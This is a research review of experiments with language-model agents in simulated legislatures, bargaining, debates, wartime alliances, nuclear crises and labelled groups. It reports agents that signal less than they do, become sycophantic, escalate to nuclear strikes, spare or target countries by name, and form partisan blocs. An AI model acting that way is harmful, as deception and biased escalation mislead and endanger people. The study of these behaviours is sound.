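The loyalty of the list members mostly shows that they followed instructions. District members were told to put the district first, but with three of the four models they usually didn't. They may not have been disobeying, because the prompt states the party's position plainly but warns that the estimated effect on the district is rough. *PoliticalSim*'s formula for what a district member gains also gives the district a weight of 0.7 and the party 0.3. The party's position counts as 1 or −1, while the district effect runs from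 −2 to 2. If the party opposes a bill that would help the district by 0.3, the district term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, less than the party's 0.3. Under the formula, the member would then gain more by voting with the party, even though the prompt says to put the district first.

The differences between models are harder to explain by their instructions, since all four had the same ones. Qwen3-14B seems to have voted largely according to who had briefed it. Its legislators supported about 90 percent of bills when only the group that would benefit had briefed them, and about 30 percent when only the group that would lose had. Gemma's votes followed the interests of its districts much more closely.

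*PoliticalSim* also removes one mechanism at a time. Removing party discipline reversed the outcome of 29 percent of bills, more than any other change. Party discipline raised the share of bills enacted by 18 to 20 percentage points with gpt-oss and Gemma but lowered it by about 12 points with Qwen. Removing any other mechanism, even just the briefings, reversed at least 16 percent of outcomes. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and running the same bills twice with nothing removed would help check this.

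The simulated elections give some evidence on whether agents respond to incentives or follow the crowd. Voters choose among seven candidates or parties, see the results as a poll and vote again. Supporters of a hopeless candidate have good reason to switch to a stronger one in a district with one seat, but much less reason when five seats are divided in proportion to the votes.

*PoliticalSim* measures vote concentration with the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. If two candidates each get half the votes, the result is 2, and if three candidates get 60, 30 and 10 percent, it is 1/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2.

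With one seat, Qwen's number fell from 4.22 to 2.27 after the poll, close to the two candidates that theory predicts. But it fell just as far under proportional representation, from 4.40 to 2.20. For gpt-oss and Gemma, too, the drop was about the same under both systems. Some switching makes sense even under proportional representation, because with only five seats a vote for a very small party can still be wasted. But these voters seem to have moved towards the leaders largely because they were leading.

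### Dividing gains by majority vote

When a majority is enough, a proposer can form a minimal winning coalition, which would lose its majority if any member left, and ignore everyone else. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes three legislators, Alice, Bob and Carol, who divide a dollar in up to three rounds. Carol can expect nothing if the first offer fails, so in theory Alice can get Carol's vote and still keep the whole dollar. But a proposer who is unsure of her own reasoning, or of the others', may pay her partner more or offer something to everyone.

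The closest experiment with language models is Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. One model plays three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for their own group. One representative chooses the final offer from a fixed list of plans, and all three vote on it. If the offer fails, each group gets a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which three groups' interests conflicted but one plan would have benefited everyone. Each game had two versions under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off. When all three groups had to agree, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone.

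GPT-4.1 probably wasn't building coalitions deliberately in the 15 deals that look like two against one. It more likely picked, for the most part, a plan that was good for its own group, and under majority rule such a plan often had enough support anyway. A proposer that was trying to build a coalition would have changed its offer when the rule required all three votes, but the proposers still offered the compromise only twice.

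Ali then studied the missed compromises in 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, all of which required unanimity. Before the offer, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could request another plan. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Second representative | Third representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second representative | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
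| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have got 57 instead of 41 by offering the other compromise. The second representative had asked for a deal that helped everybody, but someone who saw only the vote would blame that representative for blocking one. All 60 games included the same kind of request.

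Proposers got a compromise passed in only 6 of the 60 games, even though the prompt reminded them that they needed three votes. When the prompt also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, they succeeded in 31, but choosing among the four plans at random would also have produced a compromise about half the time. The voters always accepted a gain and rejected a loss, though their task was easier because the prompt compared the offer with their fallback.

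A more lasting coalition appears in *LLM Economist* (2025), where agents elect one of themselves each year to set taxes. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly put each other in office, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. The two may have been trading support, but the same thing could happen without a deal if each voted for the tax plan that suited it best.

Real legislators also trade votes across bills, which political scientists call logrolling. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) describes it as two legislators voting for each other's preferred bills so that both pass. Legislators like to keep these deals secret, so researchers usually have to infer them from voting records. A simulation would avoid this problem because researchers can read every message. Yet no published experiment seems to let language model legislators trade votes across bills. The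 party agents of Moghimifar and colleagues came closest, since they could give way on one manifesto sentence in return for support on another.

### Opponents who come to agree

Agents that start on opposite sides may also vote together because debate has brought their views closer. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American argue about topics such as gun violence and climate change for ten rounds. After every round, another model rated each agent's attitude from 1 to 7.

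The Republican agents tended to move towards the others' positions, while the Democrats and neutral agents mostly kept theirs. Because several models showed this pattern, Bandaru and colleagues suspect a bias from training. But the neutral agents usually sided with the Democrats, leaving the Republican outnumbered, so pressure from the majority could also explain the shift. In some debates among agents of the same party, attitudes became stronger instead, so how an agent's attitudes change does seem to depend on who else is in the debate.

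Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated the two effects with a control. They gave 25 agents a balanced range of opinions on a contested topic and let them discuss it for ten rounds. For the control, they ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier replies. The agents were all small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The variance in the agents' opinions, which measures how widely they are spread, fell by 44 percent even when the agents were on their own. Groups ended with less variance than solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 runs, every agent that still had a position was on the same side. So the model's own tendencies and the discussion both reduced disagreement, and the groups moved towards one side instead of meeting in the middle. Fadel and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt to prevent this, but the prompts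 mostly delayed the loss of variance by about one round.

An agent that gives in to the majority may still retain some of its original view. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a unanimous majority on factual questions. They could often still detect the fact behind the model's first answer. If the same is true of political questions, a unanimous vote could hide disagreement inside the models.

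In a simulated parliament, this drift could make an opposition much too easy to win over, and assigning a character to oppose the others may not solve the problem. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models draft constitutions for a community of AI agents, in some sessions with a hostile character called the Hegemon. The most common provisions met almost no dissent except from the Hegemon. They also report that some characters lost their assigned personality or became sycophantic.

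In *PoliticalSim*, few legislators switched sides, but they read only one round of statements and knew their party's official position. A longer debate might give a different result. Researchers could adapt Fadel and colleagues' control by having each opposition member reconsider a bill alone for as many rounds as the debate lasts. If only the members who debate come to support the bill, the debate changed their votes. If those who deliberate alone also come to support it, the cause is more likely the model itself.

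## How do agents treat allies in simulated international crises?

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) simulates the two World Wars and the Warring States period of ancient China. An agent that plays a real country may choose allies by weighing the country's position, or it may repeat the country's historical choices. The paper disguises the countries to try to prevent agents from repeating history.

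### The World Wars under disguised names

In the First World War version, eight agents play Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Each has a profile of its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policy and public mood. The simulation starts with the assassination of the Austrian archduke. In each round, agents can send messages, mobilise, declare war, propose alliances, non-intervention treaties or peace agreements, and betray agreements.

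The instructions tell each agent to identify possible allies and enemies before it acts. In all seven runs with GPT-4, Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with Serbia, as in history. But in one run, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary. In one case, Britain accepted a non-intervention treaty with Austria-Hungary in the second round, then broke it in the fifth and declared war. Hua and colleagues explain this as support for France.

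The simulated alliances are compared with history by counting an ally's ally as an ally, which divides the countries into groups. The mutual information between the simulated and historical groups then measures how much a country's simulated group reveals about its historical side.

| Conflict | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 77.8 | 60.7 | 43.3 |
| Second World War | 73.7 | 42.9 | 12.2 |
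| Warring States | 78.3 | 51.1 | 18.4 |

These numbers look like percentages but aren't. In the First World War, the historical groups have four, three and one members (the United States is alone), so a perfect match gives

$$\frac{4}{8}\ln\frac{8}{4}+\frac{3}{8}\ln\frac{8}{3}+\frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{8}{1}\approx 0.974,$$

or 97.4 after multiplying by 100. For the Warring States the maximum is only 79.6, which GPT-4 nearly reached.

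The score also fails to penalize missing alliances, which is a serious flaw. If no country allied with anyone, each group would contain one country and therefore identify its historical side exactly, so the simulation would get the same 97.4 as a perfect match. A single wrong alliance, however, can lower the score sharply. If France allied with Austria-Hungary in an otherwise perfect simulation, the two camps would merge and the score would fall to 37.7. The low scores of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 are therefore evidence of wrong alliances, and Hua and colleagues mention France and Austria-Hungary as an example. For GPT-4, the three pairs that formed in every run are better evidence than the score.

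### Did the disguise work?

Hua and colleagues changed the countries' names and some minor facts, but a country can still be recognizable from its profile. Britain's, for example, describes a small island with a large colony and a navy bigger than the next two combined.

They ran two tests of whether the models were relying on memory. In the first, they trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an invented history in which the First World War never happened. The simulated world war still broke out in every run, which they take as a sign that the simulation may not depend on training data. This evidence is weak because 108 examples may not displace what a model has learned from thousands of texts about the war. GPT-3.5 was also the model whose alliances made the least sense, so we can infer little about GPT-4 from this result.

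In the second test, the agents saw the real names and were told to replicate history. All three models then scored 97.4 by the second round and signed no non-intervention treaties. In the disguised runs, results varied between models and from run to run, and countries often signed treaties that never existed in history, so the agents weren't just copying the historical record. But the second test changed both the names and the instructions, so the effect of the names alone is unclear. A run with real names and the ordinary instructions would have helped separate the two.

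Changing the profiles is more informative. With its original, isolationist profile, the United States agent asked Britain, France, Germany and Russia for non-intervention treaties. When Hua and colleagues changed the profile to describe a patriotic, confident public, the agent asked Britain and France for military alliances in the first round of all three runs. The real United States stayed neutral in 1914, so the agent must have used its profile, although Britain and France were also the countries the United States joined in 1917.

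Agents seemed to respond more to the history in their profiles than to military strength. Cutting Germany's forces to a third or tripling France's had no clear effect on when the two countries went to war, but removing their historical grievances prevented a direct war between them. An agent that calculated its incentives carefully should have responded to both military strength and grievances. Each test used only a few runs of a 2023 model, and newer models would probably recognise the countries more easily.

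### Allies that exist only in the prompt

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 longer, more complex games against each other and against copies of themselves. The games were between two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

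Each turn, an agent assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. Both come from a list of 30 steps that runs from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal and the action can differ, and both sides act at the same time, as in Diplomacy.

One of the seven scenarios concerns alliances. The agent reads that three allied nations are watching and will reconsider their security commitments if it backs down, and that four regional partners may defect to its rival. But no agent plays these allies, and the rules give them no way to leave, so an agent that backs down loses only territory to its opponent. The scenario therefore tests how agents respond to the claim that their allies are watching.

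Given the same warning about allies, some agents took large risks and others were cautious. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis escalated to threats against major cities. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns. One GPT-5.2 agent said its objective was to preserve alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight. Each pairing played only one game, so chance may explain part of the difference.

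### Judging who can be trusted

Payne counts a signal as honest if the agent's action is within 50 points of it on a hidden scale from −95 to 1000. The agents also rated how well their opponents' signals matched their actions.

| Model | Actions that matched the signal | Rated highly credible | Rated not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% |
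| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% |

The ratings follow the record closely, which suggests that the agents used the evidence they had. The harness made this easier by listing the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. It also kept a longer memory of nuclear-level actions that far exceeded what the opponent had signaled. This was called "betrayal memory", although the players were rivals who had promised each other nothing.

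Some of the models' judgements of each other came straight from the briefing. Payne quotes GPT-5.2, playing Alpha, describing the leadership of Gemini's Beta as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk, and gives this as an example of an assessment that emerged organically. But Alpha's briefing describes Beta's leader in nearly the same words, and GPT-5.2 wrote this on the third turn, when it had seen little of Gemini's play.

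Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at the lowest levels, but at the middle levels 70 percent of its actions went further than it had signaled.

The scale produces part of this pattern because its steps are further apart at high levels. An agent that announces military exercises (40 points) and then launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as honest, but one that announces a tactical nuclear strike (450) and then takes the next step, a nuclear attack on a base in the opponent's homeland (575), does not. Claude may still have been less reliable at high levels, but counting steps instead of points would be a fairer test.

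It is also unclear whom the signals could deceive, because an agent sees its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal can therefore affect a reputation, but it can't mislead anyone about the move it accompanies.

In one simulated crisis, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns, then attacked on the nineteenth. Payne says it exploited its reputation. But on that turn GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose the same action. The simulation, which sometimes makes an action more extreme to mimic accidents, escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Gemini was badly surprised because GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour and an accident escalated the attack, not because GPT-5.2 sent a false signal that turn.

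The agents also rated their own judgement, but this did little to improve it. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and, on the same turn, threatened to attack major cities. GPT-5.2 noted that its awareness of the situation wasn't leading it to correct its mistakes, and kept underestimating its opponents. It also attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to a lack of self-control, although Claude may have been doing this deliberately.

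A reputation for keeping one's word helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.2 was credible mainly because it announced restraint and then showed it, but it lost all four games without a deadline against the other models. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. GPT-5.2 also made 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and usually followed through. Opponents backed down on the next turn after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's, so if credibility helped Claude, it did so in some other way.

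### Models compared with students

None of this shows whether people would have behaved differently. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities who had played the same crisis simulations in class. The four simulations dealt with the Middle East, the Arctic, a wildfire in the United States, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from lists of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and lists.

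| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so four models did clearly better than chance in the first round, but none clearly did in the second.

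Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and students start from similar rules of thumb and diverge as the situation gets more complex. That is plausible, but the two rounds aren't fully comparable. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so its absence lowers the second-round agreement figures. The students also discussed the first-round results before choosing again.

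The models agreed least with the students in the Arctic simulation, which centred on the dispute between the United States and the European Union over Greenland and was the closest case to a quarrel within an alliance. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and rarely reasoned in adversarial terms, so they may be poor at predicting how allies behave when they fall out. But this is one simulation with five players, and the 63 first-round decisions provide only about one student answer per question, so another class might have disagreed with this one as much as the models did.

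### What a country's name adds

In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a November blog post, Fitoussi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play both sides of the same confrontation by swapping the country names and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China.

With only 12 runs per side, the true rates are uncertain, and even zero strikes is compatible with a rate of up to about a quarter. Still, chance would very rarely produce such a large gap. The more serious limitation is that all the runs used one scenario, so a small change in wording might give a different result.

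The swap also changes both the country that Claude plays and the country it would attack. An earlier test in the same post helps to separate the two. Claude led a fictional country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery, and the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, in 21 when they were from a fictional country, and in none when they were American.

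These rates, 84 and 0 percent, are almost the same as in the swap. The target's name may therefore explain the whole result, and Claude may not have been playing a more peaceful China. To check this, one could keep an American target and change only the country Claude plays.

The pattern doesn't extend to every Claude model. Fitoussi reports that the effect in the test with different victims did not replicate on Opus 5.5 and was weaker on Haiku 5.5. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi mostly struck regardless of the victims' nationality.

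According to *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, some older models were also more likely to recommend escalation for the United States, France and Britain than for Russia or China. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that replacing country names with colours left most models about as inconsistent as before. This is compatible with the other results because a model can favour one country consistently.

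An agent may therefore spare a country because of its name, even if the two have no agreement. Unlike an arbitrary team label, a country's name is associated with a history, so this bias could look like loyalty to an old ally. None of these tests let the countries form alliances, so they don't show whether names also affect which partners an agent chooses or how long it keeps its promises.

### Three explanations and how to test them

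League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why models behave as they do in such crises. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They say Payne attributes escalation to the models themselves, while the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to training texts full of deterrence theory. League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the game.

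League and Dawson base their suspicion on a few runs of a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the agents set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the agents used nuclear weapons. The agents also described their moves in their own words, whereas Payne's agents chose from a list. League and Dawson say they can't tell which of these differences from Payne's study mattered.

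The design of the game may explain a good deal of this behavior. An agent told that its allies will defect if it backs down has a reason to stand firm, so we can't infer from its firmness that it cares about credibility in general. But the design can't be the whole explanation, since Payne's models behaved very differently under the same rules and with the same warning about allies.

League and Dawson propose three studies, in order of priority:

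1. Run one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it sets its own goals and whether it chooses moves from a list.
2. Start from a historical situation and change it step by step, to find the point at which a model stops reciting history and responds to the situation in front of it.
3. Repeat both studies with other models, to learn whether the findings apply to language models in general.

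The second study would address the doubt about WarAgent most directly. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events. A similar test for alliances could start with Europe in 1914 and gradually change Russia's profile to favour siding with Austria-Hungary over Serbia. If Russia still chose Serbia when its profile clearly favoured Austria-Hungary, the model would probably be reproducing the historical outcome.

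The first study could also have other agents play the allies watching in Payne's scenario, with the power to leave. The researchers could vary whether the prompt warns of defections. This would show whether an agent defends its reputation because allies actually leave when it backs down, or only because the prompt says they will.

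## Does a shared group label make agents form blocs?

A team colour, unlike a country's name, has no history that could lead an agent to favour it. The psychologist Henri Tajfel reported in 1970 that people favour members of their own group even when an experimenter formed the groups arbitrarily. Several experiments from 2026 test whether language model agents do the same, and two of the most detailed seem to disagree. In one, agents that could see each other's labels split into blocs in every setting. In the other, a label alone had little effect once an agent had to give something up to favour its group.

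### Elections among labelled models

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents play two games. Each group mixed three to five families of fairly small open-weight models, such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In Leader Election, the agents have 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they vote each round on whom to remove until only a few agents remain, and each removal takes about two thirds of the votes. In both games, each agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice each round.

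The group succeeds or fails together, and the rules don't reward an agent for supporting its own model family. Each game was run three times, with the families hidden, with the true families shown, and with the family names shuffled, so that a Qwen model might be told it is a Gemma agent and be labeled as one to the other agents.

The researchers look for blocs by turning each run into an agreement graph, which shows who follows whom. If agent 1 writes to agent 2 in four rounds, and in three of them agent 2's next vote matches the vote agent 1 sent, the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a weight of 3/4. A standard algorithm then sorts the agents into communities whose members are closely linked to each other, using the number of matching votes (here 3) instead of the rate.

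The researchers then score how well these communities match the labels, using adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E}{I_{\max} - E}$$

Here *I* measures how well an agent's community predicts its label, *E* is the value of *I* expected by chance, and *I*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible value. A perfect match scores 1, and communities unrelated to the labels score about 0. Because the score is corrected for chance, nine isolated agents would score 0, rather than getting the top score as in Hua and colleagues' simulated World Wars.

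Del Giudice and colleagues report factionalism only when the communities match the labels and agents follow peers who share their label more than other peers. Both results must pass statistical tests over 50 runs. By this standard, factions appeared in all 24 settings with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 settings without labels. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 without labels. With true labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion.

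When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions followed the false names. With 12 agents and equal family sizes, for example, the communities in Exclusion scored 0.58 against the displayed names and 0.03 against the real families. The agents had little way to tell that the labels were false. When asked which family they belonged to, models without a label named their own in only 35 percent of answers, and models with a false label repeated it in 78 percent.

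However, the measure counts a pair of agents that never write to each other as a pair that never agrees. If agents merely prefer to write to peers with their own label, both the communities and the preference for following one's own label will look stronger, even if a message from an outsider would have been just as persuasive. Some of the factionalism may come from this choice of recipients, since the harness makes every agent pick two per round and labels are among the few facts it has about the others. A version in which every message goes to every agent would show how much factionalism remains without that choice.

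### What the blocs cost

On average, groups with true labels took 30 percent more rounds and produced 55 percent more text than groups without labels, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The effect on success varied a lot with the game and the number of agents:

| Game | Agents | Labels hidden | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
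| Leader Election | 12 | 99.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100.0% | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages of 96 and 81 percent match the first five rows. They leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without labels.

True labels also did more damage than shuffled ones in most rows, and they produced clearer factions in Leader Election. Del Giudice and colleagues argue that the label itself causes the split, and the shuffled runs support this, though the real model family may also contribute. Copies of one model probably reason alike, and a true label helps them identify each other. The gap between true and shuffled labels is largest in Leader Election with 12 agents and small elsewhere, so it could be partly chance.

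### Loyalty or convenience?

An agent that votes with its label may be using the label to coordinate with others rather than favouring its own kind. Apart from their labels, the candidates in Leader Election differ only in name (agent_0, agent_1 and so on). An agent that wants a quick decision needs some reason to pick one of them, and "someone from my family" is a reason it can expect several others to share.

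Factions still appeared when the researchers replaced the model names with colours such as teal and coral. In Exclusion with nine agents and equal group sizes, shuffled colours scored 0.95, compared with 0.69 for shuffled model names. So the agents don't need an opinion about Qwen or Gemma to form blocs. They also don't seem to rely on recognising their own family's writing style, since factions follow the displayed labels. But these tests don't rule out that the labels simply give agents a convenient way to coordinate, because a colour serves that purpose as well as a model name. Words such as "team" and "count" also became more frequent when labels were shuffled, which is consistent with agents trying to organise a majority.

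Labels can serve as convenient meeting points and still slow decisions, as they did here, because three labels provide three meeting points. Each family can quickly agree on its own candidate, which leaves the group stuck with three candidates, none of them near three quarters of the votes. Agents without labels may settle sooner on whichever candidate is ahead.

Some messages look partisan. In one run with shuffled names, an agent labelled Gpt said that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence" and switched its vote to a Gpt candidate. In a game of Exclusion, another agent proposed removing a Gpt agent first because that would shrink the Gpt faction while the others kept their numbers. These are selected excerpts, but they show agents treating those with the same label as having a shared interest.

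The prompts may have suggested such an interest. The agents in Leader Election read that the winner will be the group's only direct channel to humans and will pass on their orders, which makes the leader sound powerful. Each agent in Exclusion reads that it wins if few enough agents remain, but not whether it still wins if the others have removed it. The number that may remain equals the size of the smallest family, so one family could be the only survivors. The rules of both games are free of stakes, as Del Giudice and colleagues say, but a model may still read stakes into them.

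The factions also depend somewhat on which models are used. Without Gemma, the score for nine agents with true labels and equal group sizes in Leader Election was 0.27, about half the 0.53 in the main experiment. The pattern remained, but its strength may differ with other models.

### When favouring one's group costs something

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) reports that labels matter much less when an agent has something to lose. The experiment covers 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society has eight agents, which Chen sorts at random into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log records what it gave and received.

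Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Favouritism is the points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus those given to the other, so it ranges from −10 to 10. Chen varies what the agent can see. The label effect is the increase in favouritism when the agent sees group labels but no log, compared with seeing neither. The history effect is the further increase when it also sees the log.

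In earlier experiments of this kind, generosity was free. The agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for example, divided a fixed number of points between other agents and could never keep any. Chen ran the same task in that form and in a form where agents could keep points for themselves. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

| | Giving is free | Giving costs the agent points |
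|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| History effect | 0.42 | 3.77 |

Part of this reversal arises because agents that can keep points have fewer to give away. In a small test of the wording, the agent kept about four of its ten points when it was allowed to and no log was visible, so it could favour anyone by at most six. A label effect of 1.84 is about 30 percent of those six points, compared with 62 percent of the points given when the agent couldn't keep any. As a share of points given, the label effect therefore fell by about half, which is still a large drop but smaller than the raw points suggest. Most models also kept fewer points once they had seen a log, so history could have a larger effect on how they divided them.

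The pattern holds for most of the other models. Twelve OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points when giving was free, and the effect fell in all twelve when giving had a cost. When giving had a cost, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 models and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11. It grew with the number of rounds in the log, up to a limit that differed between models.

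GPT-4.1-mini is a clear example, but its result depends on how the prompt is worded. Its history effect vanished (−0.10) when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger models, whose history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings.

### What agents have seen their group do

To find out what in the log causes favouritism, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. The table shows favouritism after four of these histories, with labels hidden during the decision and the option to keep points:

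| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Groups favour themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

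Favouritism nearly disappeared after an even-handed history. On all 18 models, agents that had seen their own group favour the other group did the same. Fixed loyalty to one's own label does not easily explain this, and neither does repetition of training text about Tajfel's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly refused to copy favouritism towards its own.

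GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the societies with real logs, where it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, whether or not it saw labels. But every agent there started with even splits, so none of them ever saw anything else. When given an invented partisan history, the model showed strong favouritism. A test in which a model meets only copies of itself can therefore miss how it would behave among partisan agents unlike itself.

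Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, and calls Astra a pure conformist. Reciprocity explains Astra's results about as well. If each group favours itself, an agent's fellow members have been generous to it, and it may be repaying them. Astra showed favouritism of 4.96 when it saw only what others had done, but 0.23 when it saw only its own past choices. It also sided firmly with a generous outsider over a stingy insider, as most of the stronger models did.

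Reciprocity can't fully explain the other models' behavior, because history also affected how they treated strangers. With real logs, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect was 3.49 points when the candidates were two newcomers it knew only by their group labels. The newcomers had done nothing for the agent to repay, so it must have inferred something from the labels. Labels therefore still matter in Chen's societies, mainly because agents apply what they have learned about a group to members they have never met.

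### Mistreatment by one's own group

Chen also tested what happens when a group turns on one of its members. In invented log entries for five more rounds, two named members of the agent's own group target it while the rest go along. Chen calls this betrayal, although it doesn't involve a broken promise.

The agents then rated how strongly they identified with each group. The difference between the two ratings fell by 3 to 9 points on all 15 OpenAI models and turned negative, so the agents now identified more with the other group. On 12 models, they also gave much less to members who had not taken part. They mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points rather than giving them to the other group.

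Chen next compared three attempts at repair: the two offenders apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. For GPT-4.1, the difference in identification 15 rounds after the mistreatment was −2.1 with no repair, −0.9 after an apology or repayment, and +0.3 after a reprimand. The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. After all three kinds of repair, the stronger models still gave about 0 of 10 points to the offenders who had mistreated them.

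Chen's explanation is that the agent responds to the group's norms, and a reprimand shows that the group disapproves of the mistreatment. That is plausible, but the reprimand also comes from more members. The apology changes the record of two members, while the reprimand changes the record of all the bystanders, who make up most of the group the agent is rating. If bystanders who apologised for standing by restored the group's rating just as much, the number of members making amends would matter more than the public condemnation.

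To see whether agents would act on their dissatisfaction, Chen added a neutral third group and let agents spend 3 of their 10 points to change groups. On 13 of the 15 models, no agent left if it had not been mistreated. On 14 models, 92 to 100 percent left after their own group mistreated them. Many also left when the other group had mistreated them and their own group had done nothing wrong. On GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, all of them did, although none had said they wanted to leave. Most moved to the neutral group, so they were probably escaping the conflict more than abandoning their allies.

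Money was a much weaker reason to leave. In societies with rich and poor groups, Chen made 2,304 offers to change groups for free. On eight models, no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10 percent did. When the richest other group invited them, 93 percent of GPT-4o agents moved, but at most 3 percent did on six of the stronger models. On 14 of 15 models, agents who did move soon favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one, so it wasn't a lasting attachment to the group's name that kept agents from leaving.

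### Can both results be right?

The two experiments are more compatible than they first appear. In Leader Election and Exclusion, an agent gives up nothing of its own by voting with its label, which is the condition in which Chen finds labels most powerful. Favouring its family does make the whole group more likely to fail, but that loss is shared and comes later, so it may be easy to overlook when choosing a single vote.

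Chen's history effect may also occur in the elections. A slight preference for one's own label in the first round would soon give agents evidence that others vote by label, and each round would then strengthen the blocs. Del Giudice and colleagues could check this with their existing data. If votes follow labels in the first round, before anyone has received a message, the label alone is enough to start a bloc. If the pattern appears only later, the agents must be learning it from each other.

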